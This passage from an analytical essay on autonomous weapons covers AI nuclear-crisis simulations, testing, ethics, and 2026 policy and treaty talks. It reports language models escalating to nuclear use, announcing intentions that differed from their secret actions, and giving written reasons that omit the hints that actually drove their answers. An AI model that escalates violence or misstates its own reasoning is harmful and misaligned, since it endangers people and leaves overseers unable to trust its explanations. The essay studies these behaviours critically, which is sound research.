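Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested newer models in longer crises. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each model played each rival six times and itself once. Every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. Occasionally, the simulation replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive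 one to represent an accident, and only the side whose action was replaced was told it was accidental.

The table shows how often each model reached each of three levels of escalation. A model's game against itself counts as two appearances, so each model had 14 appearances, and one appearance is about 7%.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use or higher | Strategic nuclear threat or higher | Full strategic nuclear war |
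|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Gemini deliberately chose full nuclear war. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but only because the accident rule escalated its choices, which were a final nuclear warning and an expanded nuclear campaign. No model chose any of the eight options involving concession or surrender, even when losing. The mildest action any model took was returning to the starting position, which made up about 7% of choices.

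Deadlines seemed to change GPT-5.2's behaviour the most. In games without a deadline, it was cautious and lost all four that it played against other models. In games with one, it won six of eight, and its median peak on Payne's 1,000-point escalation scale rose from 175 to 900. The deadlines came with particular scenarios, so Payne cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. Still, a drone low on fuel also faces a deadline, so a model that was restrained in untimed tests might not stay restrained on a mission.

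### From simulated to real conduct

None of this shows how often a model would start a real war. The models in Payne's study played a game that one side had to win, with a set list of moves and no real casualties. Twenty-one games are also too few to measure precisely how often models make rare choices. Rivera and colleagues describe their simulations as a proof of concept and warn that details of the prompts probably affected the results.

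The language of the prompt might also matter. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) points out that Payne ran all his games in English and cites earlier research in which models expressed different values in different languages. An army would need to test a model in the language its officers use.

High rates of escalation are also hard to interpret without a human comparison, since people might have escalated in the same game. Payne cites a study by Lamparth and colleagues that compared models with national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models were more aggressive, and their choices depended strongly on how the researchers described the scenario. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) compares eight models' choices in a simulated dispute over Greenland with states' behavior in real territorial disputes between 1945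 and 2015. Such comparisons are more informative than a count of nuclear strikes alone, although real governments knew that their choices could kill people.

It is even harder to predict from simulated crises how a model would handle a single strike. A model that threatens nuclear war when playing a president might be careful about striking a lorry near a school, or the reverse. Rivera and colleagues thought that armies were more likely to use language models as advisers than to let them act alone, but warned that officers might come to follow the advice with very little thought.

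### Whether written reasons explain a decision

Language models appear easier to inspect than image classifiers because they can write out their reasons. Payne collected about 780,000 words of such reasoning. If a weapon's model wrote that it had considered a nearby hospital and decided to wait, an investigator might conclude that it waited because of the hospital.

That conclusion is not safe, because models can give plausible reasons that leave out what actually influenced them. Turpin and colleagues showed this in 2023 by giving models multiple-choice examples in which the correct answer was always "A". The models then tended to pick "A" for new questions, even when it was wrong, and almost never mentioned the pattern in their explanations. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic put hints in questions. When a hint changed its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model trained to reason in writing before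 it answers, mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time.

Payne's games show a different gap, between writing down a warning and acting on it. In one game, Claude wrote that it "may be under-weighing the risks of continued escalation" and then escalated to a strategic nuclear threat in the same turn. Gemini wrote that its opponent's bluffs might conceal a real strike, but still predicted restraint and lost.

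Written reasoning may still reveal that a model has misread an order or invented a fact, and it gives investigators ideas to test. To find out whether the hospital affected the decision, they could remove it from the description, keep everything else the same and run the model many times. If the model waits as often without the hospital, the hospital was probably not the reason. The same method works on the other designs and does not depend on how well a system explains itself.

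### What tests can establish

Tests can establish the most about a rule-based governor. If its rules depend on 20 statements that can each be true or false, there are about a million combinations, and a computer can check them all. Formal verification can cover every combination for larger sets of rules. Engineers could use it to prove that the software never approves an attack when it has registered a hospital in the blast area. The proof would not cover a hospital that the sensors or the map had missed.

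For the abstention rule, testers need to check whether scores match results. If 97 of 100 objects scored 0.97 turn out to be genuine, the true rate is probably between about 91% and 99%. That would rule out a rate of 70%, but the lower end is close to the 90% threshold, so testers would need more cases to be confident that the true rate is well above it. They would also have to repeat the test in fog, at night and against new equipment.

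To show with 95% confidence that a weapon wrongly strikes in fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases, testers need about 3,000 independent trials without a wrongful strike. Repeating this for every combination of three kinds of terrain, two seasons, and day and night would take 36,000 trials. The trials should also include difficult cases, such as a bus beside a radar, because success over an empty desert doesn't show that a weapon can handle them. Simulation makes this many trials practical, but the results then depend on how closely the simulated images match real ones.

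Armies could test advance directives and price tags against records of past strikes. They could check how often the situation changed between planning and impact, and whether these limits would have stopped the strikes that killed civilians. This would show how long judgments made in advance usually stay valid. It could not reveal situations that are missing from the records and that planners have not thought of.

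Language models are cheap to test repeatedly, and researchers are widening the range of scenarios. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), for example, covers arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons as well as escalation. But a different wording, language or model version can change how a model behaves, so an army would have to repeat the tests after every update. Rivera and colleagues concluded in 2024 that there was no reliable way to evaluate how such models would react in complex, real situations. Payne's results with newer models give little reason to think the problem has gone away.

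Parts that pass separate tests may still fail to work together. Cools and Maathuis report that even a strong reliability framework cannot fully guarantee a weapon's performance, because its subsystems interact unpredictably and may meet unexpected situations. For example, a governor might correctly block an attack while the flight software keeps the armed drone circling over a town until its fuel runs out. Most tests also measure average performance, but an enemy will look for the conditions in which the weapon performs worst.

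Testers therefore have to try out the complete weapon while a team tries to deceive it, and count both wrongful strikes and failures to fire when it should. A weapon that never fired would pass every test for wrongful strikes, but no army would use it. If a weapon held fire too often, commanders under pressure might lower its threshold for firing, and each change to the threshold would require a new estimate of how many wrongful strikes to expect.

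## Whether a machine's checks amount to deliberation

Arkin's ethical governor met the working definition of deliberation in its simulations, since it weighed evidence, checked for reasons against a strike and sometimes blocked one. A weapon with reliable sensors and a sound rule for holding fire might do the same in the field for a narrow class of targets. Many philosophers and lawyers would still deny that this is deliberation, because they use the word for a fuller kind of moral judgment.

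### Three claims about machines

Critics of autonomous weapons make three claims that are easy to confuse, and different evidence bears on each.

| Claim | What would support it | What cannot settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Machines cannot deliberate well enough now | Failures in realistic tests of current weapons | Theories of what a mind is |
| Machines never could | A sound argument that judgment needs something no machine can have | Failures of current weapons |
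| Machines should not decide who dies, even if they could deliberate | An argument about what soldiers owe the people they kill | Error rates alone |

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants a ban on fully autonomous weapons, once made two claims on its website without distinguishing them, in a passage quoted in the philosophy blog post *Should We Stop Killer Robots?* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2015). The campaign wrote that letting machines make life-or-death decisions "crosses a fundamental moral line" and that robots would lack human judgment and the ability to understand context. Engineers might one day prove the second claim wrong, but the first could still be true.

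Noel Sharkey, a roboticist and prominent spokesman for the campaign against autonomous weapons, wrote in 2010 that no robot or AI system had the properties needed to tell combatants from civilians. Tests can confirm or refute this claim because it is about existing machines. The evidence still supports it when the targets are people in a town. The claim is much weaker for submarines in deep water or attack drones over Kyiv, because few civilian objects there look similar. This evidence doesn't show what machines could do in fifty years.

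### Whether rules can capture judgment

In 2015, the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser offered an argument that machines never could exercise moral judgment. Philosophical Disquisitions sets it out roughly like this:

1. A weapon can exercise moral judgment only if people can write that judgment down as a complete list of rules.
2. Nobody can write moral judgment down in this way.
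3. Therefore an autonomous weapon cannot exercise moral judgment.

The second premise has a long history in philosophy. John McDowell argued in 1979 that however subtle a moral code was, cases would keep turning up in which applying it mechanically seemed wrong.

The law of armed conflict contains many such cases. Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and Respect*, points out that the number of civilian deaths an attack may risk depends on its military advantage, whether the same thing could be achieved another way, and whether the chance to attack will come again. Doubt about whether someone is a combatant raises similar problems, since in some places men carry rifles as a matter of honour and children climb on old tanks in playgrounds. The philosopher Peter Asaro compares applying this law to what a court does when it interprets general rules for each case. Bellaby (2021), in *Can AI Weapons Make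 Ethical Decisions?*, concludes that autonomous weapons cannot be full ethical agents because of the restrictions of their coding.

The first premise is the weaker one. Philosophical Disquisitions replies that a machine can learn from examples instead of following principles a programmer has spelled out. This reply has become stronger since 2015, because language models can now discuss dilemmas nobody wrote rules for.

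However, this shows only that a machine can do without explicit rules, not that it would learn good judgment. A network learns to recognise tanks from pictures whose labels most people would agree on. To learn proportionality, it would need past attacks labelled "excessive" or "not excessive", and experienced officers and lawyers would disagree about many of them. The network would then learn to judge attacks as whoever chose the labels did. Testers would also find its judgments harder to check than the governor's written rules.

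Another reply is that soldiers use rough rules too, and that the law often requires less interpretation than critics suppose. Wood (2026), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, gives surrender as an example. The law protects soldiers who clearly express an intention to surrender, so their opponents do not have to guess at their intentions. The duty to spare wounded soldiers depends on what an attacker could reasonably know. Infantry clearing a trench can often see that someone can no longer fight, but the pilot of a fast jet usually cannot.

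Wood extends this to wars in which fighters wear no uniform. Soldiers there often have to hold fire until somebody uses a weapon against them or people they are protecting, and he thinks software could follow the same rule. The software would miss lookouts and people who direct mortar fire by telephone, who may also be lawful targets. Wood answers that a cautious weapon would treat them all as civilians.

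This is a good reply for some questions about who is a lawful target. It is weaker on proportionality, because a sensor cannot detect whether civilian harm is "excessive".

Designers could have the weapon refer hard cases to a person. Sparrow objects that if we cannot trust a machine to make ethical judgments, we cannot trust it to know when those judgments are unreliable. He is right that it would not recognise every hard case, but it could follow a cruder rule, such as holding fire whenever it detects anyone within 300 metres of a radar. That rule requires no moral judgment, though it would prevent many lawful attacks. It would also fail when the sensors cannot detect what makes a case hard, such as when a radar crew inside a vehicle wants to surrender but has lost its radio. Sparrow adds that a weapon that has to refer cases to a person loses much of its speed and its ability to work without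 a radio link, which are two of the main reasons for making it autonomous.

### Acting for the right reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser have a second argument, which would apply even if machines always chose lawful targets:

1. Anyone who decides to kill a person in war should do so for the right moral reasons.
2. Acting for a reason takes mental states such as beliefs and desires, and probably consciousness.
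3. Autonomous weapons have no such states.
4. Therefore something is wrong with letting them decide whom to kill, even if every strike is lawful.

To support the first premise, they imagine a sociopathic soldier who obeys every rule but does not care about the deaths he causes. They think we should be uneasy about an army that recruited such soldiers on purpose, and equally uneasy about one that relied on autonomous weapons. They regard this as a strong reason against using the weapons, but accept that large enough benefits could outweigh it.

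Two of the three later pointed out a weakness in the objection that a machine cannot act for the right reasons. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins (2020), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, write that it "cuts both ways", because such a machine cannot act out of hatred or revenge either. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) goes further, arguing that it is better to send such a weapon than soldiers who will probably, but not certainly, act for the right reasons. On this view, motives alone justify preferring soldiers only if the soldiers are ideal.

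That conclusion depends on how bad it is to kill for no reason. If 90 out of 100 soldiers would kill for the right reasons and 10 out of hatred, replacing them all with machines would remove 10 bad motives but also 90 good ones. Someone who thinks killing for no reason is nearly as bad as killing out of hatred would not consider this an improvement.

Heller (2023), in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, replies that the reasons that matter belong to the people who chose the weapon's targeting rules and launched it, not to the weapon. In his view, weapons apply rules that people gave them, such as a threshold for firing, and do not decide anything themselves.

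The ICRC argued in 2018 that this link between people and killing is too loose, because the user does not choose the particular target. Heller answers that soldiers have long used force without choosing one. Since the 1960s, helicopter crews have been able to drop the Mark 46 torpedo after a sonar contact, and it then attacks any submarine it finds within range. In barrage fire, troops fill an area with shells or bullets instead of aiming at a particular target.

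These examples show that soldiers have often attacked without choosing each victim. But the torpedo's crew has already detected something that is probably a submarine, whereas a commander may send a drone to search a district where nobody has found a target yet. And as Sparrow observes, the more advocates praise a weapon's ability to make complex decisions, the harder it is to believe that it merely carries out its user's intentions.

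### Respect for the people killed

Sparrow's own argument concerns the victim. He bases it on a 1972 essay by Thomas Nagel about the moral limits of war, and it runs roughly as follows:

1. Even in war, soldiers must treat the people they attack as persons.
2. This requires a relationship between people, in which the attacker acknowledges what makes the other person a legitimate target.
3. When a weapon selects the target, no such relationship exists.
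4. Therefore the killing is disrespectful, even if the target is lawful.

Sparrow himself doubts the third premise. An officer who launches a cruise missile at coordinates usually doesn't know who will die, and a landmine kills whoever steps on it. If soldiers can use those weapons with respect for their victims, a commander could perhaps launch an autonomous weapon with the same respect. Heller makes a similar point about high-altitude bombing and remotely piloted drones. He adds that even soldiers who see their enemies rarely have time in a firefight to think about the value of the lives they take.

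The comparison shows that autonomous weapons are not unique in this respect, but it does not show that they are acceptable. It could equally be a reason to object to the older weapons. Most states have banned anti-personnel mines, so an autonomous weapon's resemblance to a landmine does little to justify its use.

Sparrow bases his case against autonomous weapons on convention. He argues that what counts as respect depends partly on what people believe it requires. Mutilating an enemy's corpse causes the dead person no suffering, but armies treat it as a crime because it expresses contempt. In surveys, many people have objected strongly to robots that kill, and Sparrow takes this as evidence that using them expresses contempt too. He admits that this makes the case weaker than critics of the weapons might like, but thinks it is strong enough to justify a treaty that bans them as evil in themselves.

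Skerker and colleagues object that other means of war in this category, such as poison gas and starvation, cause gratuitous suffering, whereas a missile from an autonomous weapon hurts no more than the same missile from a pilot. In *Robots as “Evil Means”?* (2016), a reply to criticism from Jenkins and Purves, Sparrow had already considered defining the category instead as weapons that nobody could use lawfully. That definition would exclude even mines, which can lawfully protect a military base if its owners mark and fence the minefield. Defining the category by convention avoids this difficulty, but conventions can change. If people became used to autonomous weapons, Sparrow's argument would lose much of its force even though the weapons were the same.

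Skerker and colleagues offer a replacement argument, meant to apply to autonomous weapons but not to long-range ones. They start from the idea that opposing soldiers give up their right not to be attacked by each other. They hold that a person can give up such a right only to someone who can bear duties in return and understands the value of human life. A machine can do neither, so soldiers have never given machines permission to target them, and an officer cannot pass on to a machine a permission that belongs to people. Similarly, an accountant who has permission to read a client's papers may not send them to another firm.

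This explains why a rifle is different, since the soldier who fires it does the targeting. But the analogy helps only if an autonomous weapon resembles the other firm. An accountant who puts the client's figures into a spreadsheet has not broken the client's trust, and Heller would probably say the weapon is more like the spreadsheet. The argument also depends on a disputed theory of why soldiers may kill each other. Skerker and colleagues present the argument mainly as an explanation of why many people find killing by autonomous weapons grotesque, and one of them says in a footnote that he does not find death by robot worse than death by terrorist.

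The arguments about respect are strongest against weapons that target people, and better sensors would not resolve them. They do not apply to an interceptor that destroys a drone with nobody on board.

### Whether fewer mistakes would be enough

For Arkin, what matters most is how many people die wrongly. His argument has three steps:

1. The standard for a weapon is how well human soldiers behave, not perfection.
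2. Machines could eventually make fewer wrongful attacks than soldiers do.
3. If they did, using them would spare innocent lives, which is a strong moral reason to use them.

He supports the second step by arguing that a robot can take more risks to be sure of its target because it does not have to protect itself. He also argues that it feels no fear or anger, may have better sensors, and can combine information faster. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) adds that any argument against the weapons must outweigh moral reasons of this kind.

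Philosophical Disquisitions describes a hypothetical soldier who has sound moral judgment but picks the wrong target 20% of the time, and a machine that has no moral judgment but picks the wrong target 5% of the time. If those figures are right, the argument for sending the machine is persuasive, because it would be hard to explain to the extra victims why the army had sent the soldier.

However, the 20% and 5% are invented, and no army has published figures that would allow a real comparison. According to *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems*, Arkin's low opinion of soldiers rests mainly on a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq, in which many admitted abuses or did not know what counts as a war crime. Such surveys are good evidence of misconduct, but they do not measure how often soldiers mistake a farmer for a fighter, which is the error a weapon's classifier is most likely to make.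 The Pentagon compared Maven with human analysts only on identifying objects, not on deciding whether to strike.

A fair comparison would give people and machines the same cases and the same information, and count wrongful attacks in the same way. Even then, a single overall error rate could mislead. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* argues that critics are wrong to treat reliability as a simple measure, and the same applies to supporters. Suppose soldiers attack the wrong target 10% of the time everywhere, while a machine does so 2% of the time in open country and 30% of the time in towns. If nine out of ten attacks are in open country, the machine's average error rate is 4.8%, less than half the soldiers' rate. If half the attacks are in towns, its average is 16%, which is worse than the soldiers' rate.

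Errors shared by a whole fleet are another problem. Suppose soldiers carry out 1,000 strikes, each with an independent 2% chance of being wrong. They will make about 20 wrongful strikes, and almost always between 10 and 30. Now suppose 1,000 copies of a weapon have a 5% chance of sharing a hidden fault that would cause 200 wrongful strikes, and otherwise make no mistakes. On average, the weapons make 10 wrongful strikes, half as many as the soldiers, but they have a 5% chance of making 200.

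Someone who cares only about the average should choose the weapons, but a government might reasonably refuse them if 200 wrongful strikes in one night could start a war. The 5% figure may also be too low, because an opponent who finds the fault can trigger it deliberately.

Shared software has an advantage too, since one correction can repair every copy, but how much this helps depends on how quickly somebody notices the error. An army that sends ten weapons at a time and inspects the results might stop after a few errors, which it cannot do if it launches all 1,000 at once. The difference between independent and shared errors is one of degree, because people can also share a mistake. Everyone who reviewed the school in Minab, for example, relied on the same false database entry.

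Sparrow also rejects Arkin's first step. Soldiers who negligently kill two civilians for every ten enemies cannot excuse themselves by pointing out that other units kill three. We expect them not to kill any civilians through negligence, because they have the power and freedom not to. In his view, someone would have to care only about the number of civilian deaths to justify sending a machine that is likely to break the rules. This is a serious objection to using a careless weapon when a careful alternative exists, but it is less convincing if every available alternative, including not attacking, would probably kill more civilians.

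### Comparing machines with real people

Heller thinks critics compare machines to an imaginary soldier who sees the battlefield accurately, thinks rationally, controls his fear and anger, and reliably does what he has decided to do. He argues that real soldiers suffer from bias, exhaustion and stress, especially in combat. He applies the same reasoning to compassion. In *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI*, Jenkins and Purves (2016) mention empathy as one of the capacities that people need for moral decisions and robots probably lack. Heller replies that compassion can also lead to bad results in combat, and that anger and stress do far more harm than compassion does good.

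The crew of the Vincennes is a good example of Heller's criticism, which defeats any argument that assumes humans will decide carefully. But the criticism does not show that machines are better. Heller writes that it is "only a matter of time" before autonomous weapons follow the law better than soldiers ever have. This prediction compares real soldiers with machines that nobody has built. Those machines will also contain human mistakes, because people choose their training data and target profiles. Patriot's overly broad profile for anti-radiation missiles was a human error that the machine then applied to a friendly aircraft.

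Heller's point also has no bearing on the third claim, that machines should not decide even if they could. Christof Heyns, a former United Nations expert on unlawful killings, held that a machine cannot do justice to the gravity of a decision to kill, even if it is more accurate than people, so someone who agrees with him can still accept everything Heller says about human weakness.

Heller accepts that the strongest objection is that a democracy's leaders may go to war more readily if machines reduce its losses, and perhaps civilian deaths as well. Halving the wrongful deaths in each war would save nobody if there were twice as many wars. He notes that most weapons of the past century have had the same effect.

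### Letting the commander deliberate

Wood avoids much of this dispute by denying that the weapon needs to deliberate. A rifle cannot tell a soldier from a civilian, and the law places the duties on the people who use it, not on the rifle. An autonomous weapon, he argues, only "executes processes" on their behalf, so a commander who understands its limits can deliberate for it. *A case for "killer robots"* quotes the philosopher Burri, who similarly argues that such weapons need not be "morally sophisticated deliberators" if a conscientious officer uses them only where they can recognise permissible targets.

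Wood's main example is an enemy headquarters in a city. Most people inside are soldiers, but five to ten are civilians, such as cleaners and secretaries. He assumes the building is important enough to justify up to 20 civilian deaths. The commander could bomb it, which would kill everyone inside, or send a small armed drone that recognises uniforms well but sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol. The drone would probably kill all the soldiers and three to five civilians. Wood concludes that if the bomb is lawful, the drone is too, and that the duty to minimise civilian harm would normally require the commander to use the drone.

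One objection is that the bomb kills civilians incidentally, while the drone singles them out. Wood replies that the commander is attacking the headquarters with the same intention in both cases. Critics may not accept this, since a commander who knows that the software selects people with mops has chosen a method that selects some civilians. But the civilians who survive only because the commander chose the drone have a strong reason to agree with Wood.

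His conclusion depends on the commander knowing that the drone will kill three to five civilians and not nine. That knowledge has to come from tests in similar buildings. The quality of the commander's deliberation is limited by the evidence about the weapon, and there may be very little evidence about new software.

### When circumstances change after launch

Wood compares an autonomous weapon after launch to a guided missile or an artillery shell, which also follows a course that people set beforehand. The lawyer Mary Ellen O'Connell thinks this comparison leaves out an essential decision. As MacIntosh describes her objection, a person should exercise judgment when a weapon is about to kill someone, because that is the last moment to reconsider.

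Nobody can reconsider a shell in flight either, but it usually lands within a minute or two. If the drone reaches the headquarters ten minutes after launch, the commander's estimate is probably still good. But if it waits six hours for a general to arrive, the building may by then hold twice as many civilians, the soldiers inside may have surrendered to other troops, or the two governments may have agreed to a ceasefire. Wood accepts that a weapon without limits on time and area could be very dangerous.

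The commander can prepare for some of these changes. If the drone can count people, the commander can set it to leave when there are more than expected. A ceasefire is easy to foresee but leaves no visible sign at the headquarters, so the drone needs a radio link or a short time limit. Only a person who is watching and able to intervene can take into account a change that nobody foresaw.

The commander's deliberation can therefore replace the machine's for as long as the facts it relied on remain true. In a longer search without a radio link, civilians depend on the weapon's own checks, and the doubts about machine judgment apply again. Those doubts apply most to weapons that target people, because a person can become protected in a moment by surrendering.

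The law may not correct this by itself. Wood cites the Rendulic rule, named after a German general tried by an American court after the Second World War. Under this rule, courts judge commanders on the information reasonably available to them when they made the decision. A commander who loses contact with a drone after launching it receives no later information on which to be judged. Taken alone, the rule could give officers a reason to choose weapons that cannot send information back. The duty to take feasible precautions should limit this, since it covers the choice of weapon. A commander who could have used a drone with a working link, and had no good military reason not to, would have a poor defence.

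## What laws and policies require of human judgment

No treaty expressly requires a commander to keep a working link to a weapon. Several treaties restrict landmines, but none deals with autonomous weapons as a class, so the general law of armed conflict governs them. States that have joined Additional Protocol I must check whether a new weapon would be lawful before they adopt it. The United States, Israel and Turkey have not joined, although the Pentagon carries out such reviews as a matter of policy. More specific rules on human judgment come from national policies, which a government can change by itself, and from a non-treaty report that diplomats agreed on in Geneva in September 2026.

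### The American directive

Under Directive 3000.09, designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of ...". A manufacturer can comply by building a weapon that lets its users think carefully, whether or not they do. The directive separately requires those users to act with appropriate care and follow the law of war. News reports often describe the design requirement as a duty to exercise judgment, as does Fakti.bg's *US, Russia soften global rules on AI weapons*, a Bulgarian retelling of a Washington Post investigation.

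The directive does not define "appropriate". In 2018 the United States told the UN expert group on these weapons that the right level of judgment depends on the weapon, the kind of warfare and the function within the weapon. Judgment also does not have to mean control. A commander who decides where, when and why to launch a Harpy may have exercised enough judgment, even though nobody will see the target radar before the strike. Like the 2012 version, the directive does not require a human in the loop.

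The main safeguard in US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 is a review by senior officials before development and again before the weapon enters service. Some weapons are exempt, including supervised systems that defend ships and bases against sudden attacks, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review when the military need is urgent.

Press coverage in September 2026 still treated the January 2023 version of the directive as the Pentagon's policy, but officials now interpret it in a different setting. The revised targeting doctrine reportedly uses "human in the loop" more loosely, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has cut the civilian-harm teams. *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, a commentary from the Canadian think tank CIGI, quotes his call for "maximum lethality, not tepid legality". His words do not change the directive, but officials who work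 for him decide which level of human judgment is appropriate.

### Britain's version

Britain's 2022 policy paper *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* opposes weapons that operate without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement" throughout their life cycle. This sounds stricter than the American phrase because it refers to actual involvement rather than what a design allows. But the paper also rejects a general requirement for people to supervise weapons in real time, because of cases such as a ship's defence against very fast missiles, so involvement can take place during design, testing or planning.

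The two policies differ less in practice than their wording suggests. Both let the context determine how much a person has to do, and both leave the armed forces that want to use the weapon to assess that context. Britain has also been slow to support firmer rules. The British campaign group Article 36 reports in *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* that Britain did not join a September 2025 statement in which 42 states called the UN draft ready for negotiation.

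### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026, Anthropic, a Pentagon supplier whose language model Claude is used in the Maven targeting system, tried to set a firmer limit by contract. It refused to allow its models to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon demanded access for all lawful purposes.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said such weapons might prove important for national defence, but that current models were not reliable enough and would endanger both soldiers and civilians. He offered to work with the Pentagon to make them more reliable. The Pentagon replied that it did not want to use AI in weapons without human involvement, but that a private company could not decide which lawful operations the armed forces carried out.

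On 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, which would keep it out of military contracts. Anthropic sued. In late March, a federal judge in California provisionally blocked these measures, finding that they were probably retaliation for the company's public stance. In April, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation under a different law. The company remained shut out of Pentagon contracts but could work for other agencies while the cases continued. Neither ruling settled whether the designations were lawful.

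Both sides said they did not want fully autonomous weapons based on current models, so they mainly disagreed about who should decide. The Pentagon has a point that elected governments, not suppliers, should set military policy. But limiting access to "all lawful purposes" gives little protection, because no law specifically bans such weapons and the directive permits them after review. OpenAI, which reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours, said its contract ruled out directing autonomous weapons wherever law or Pentagon policy requires human control. The directive uses the phrase "human judgment" rather than "human control", so that clause may exclude very little.

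Anthropic's limit also has a gap, because it covered only weapons that select and attack targets with nobody involved. It did not cover Maven, where people approved the targets. A strike like the one on the school in Minab, the day after Trump's order, would not have broken the limit.

### The experts' report of September 2026

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a treaty with 128 member states that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its expert group on autonomous weapons spent three years drafting elements of a possible instrument and adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) dates the end of the session to the early hours of 5 September. The dates differ because the chair had proposed to "stop the clock" so the meeting could run past its deadline.

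The group describes an autonomous weapon by what it can do. Shortly before the adoption, the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, explained how members understood the description, according to an unofficial, machine-generated United Nations transcript. They took it to cover any weapon that can identify, select and engage targets without an operator's intervention, regardless of its intended use. On that reading, an air-defence battery with an automatic mode would count even if its crew always fired by hand.

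The description covers weapons that pick objects from a category, such as any tank in an area, but not weapons that attack a "specific group of targets" determined by the people planning or carrying out the attack, such as one particular formation. The Pentagon draws a similar line between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Both leave it unclear how to classify a weapon if the formation it was sent to attack scatters before the weapon arrives.

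In December 2025, the CCW's expert group on lethal autonomous weapons (the GGE on LAWS) was using a draft that shows what members meant by "context-appropriate human judgement and control". For identification, a person would have to assess the legal obligations, particularly the effects of the weapon's functions for identifying, selecting and engaging targets. States would also test the weapon in realistic simulations, train its users, and try to prevent automation bias, though the draft named no method for preventing it.

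It limited the types of targets, the duration and area of use, and the number of attacks the weapon could carry out by itself. It also barred the weapon from significantly changing the mission's parameters without a person's involvement. States would make sure that someone could deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" that it could destroy or disable itself. A weapon with a self-destruct timer could meet this last condition even if nobody could recall it.

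Nearly all these measures were things states "should" do. Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, reports that some observers wanted legal reviews, testing and training to be obligations instead.

By September, the chair and other delegates were speaking of "control and human judgment", without "context-appropriate". Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that this created no new legal standard and did not mean constant direct control over a weapon. It added that a weapon could act autonomously within parameters a person had authorised beforehand. If other states read the text this way, a commander could satisfy it entirely before launch.

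### What the United States and Russia removed

The Washington Post reported in September that American and Russian diplomats had deleted a requirement for a person to check targets identified by AI. The Post relied on documents and three people familiar with the talks. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) describes the requirement as covering AI-selected targets in general, while Fakti.bg says it covered "certain" targets.

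Good evidence supports the broader claim that the two countries weakened the text. Human Rights Watch names both among the states that insisted on changes. The final version dropped references to design and development, to ethical considerations, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. It also narrowed the scope from all international law to the law of armed conflict. Austria later told a preparatory meeting that "a few delegations" had demanded changes at the last minute, some of them fundamental, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

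On 3 September the chair circulated a revised draft. France, Canada and South Korea were ready to accept it, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of that day's session. Switzerland called it a minimum and warned against further deletions. The chair had already removed a paragraph on manufacturing and transferring unlawful weapons, so not every deletion was the work of Washington or Moscow. He removed it because some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language and "should" risked weakening existing duties.

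The specific claim about human review is harder to confirm. The December draft does not require a person to check each target, or any class of targets, that AI proposes. Its nearest provision covers a person's assessment of legal obligations. In August, ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) listed the parts of the July draft that states had to keep, but the list did not include a rule on reviewing AI-proposed targets. Human Rights Watch does not mention such a rule in its list of cuts either.

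A clause could have been added to the text in the last days and then removed. The Post's sources may also have been describing the assessment provision in plainer words. A duty to check every target would have been odd in this document, since autonomous weapons are defined by their ability to select and attack targets without further human involvement.

Acheson reports that observers were already complaining in January that earlier agreed language on predictability and reliability was missing. The July draft included both concepts but the September report did not, so their removal undid a recent addition rather than a settled point.

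### The review conference of November 2026

The experts' report went to a conference of all the treaty's members in Geneva, scheduled for 16 to 20 November. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day by objecting to observers taking part, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*. The delegates finished in the early hours of 21 November.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 changed over a week of talks. By Friday the "protocol" had become a "framework protocol", and overnight it became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At about 2:00, the draft mandate was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to the mention of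 prohibitions, and neither was in the text by 3:30. The final mandate is to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

The work is to continue until 2028. It is undecided whether the result will be binding, and any member can block it. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a significant step but conceded that it fell short of what the Secretary-General had wanted (LB.ua, a Ukrainian outlet, 2026). The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, also called it a significant step forward, in a statement reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). Løvold, who supports a treaty, concludes that states wanting real rules must now seek them elsewhere.

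Russia took the clearest position, telling the preparatory meeting in September that existing law fully covers autonomous weapons, that it saw no convincing argument for further restrictions, and that each state should choose its own form of human control.

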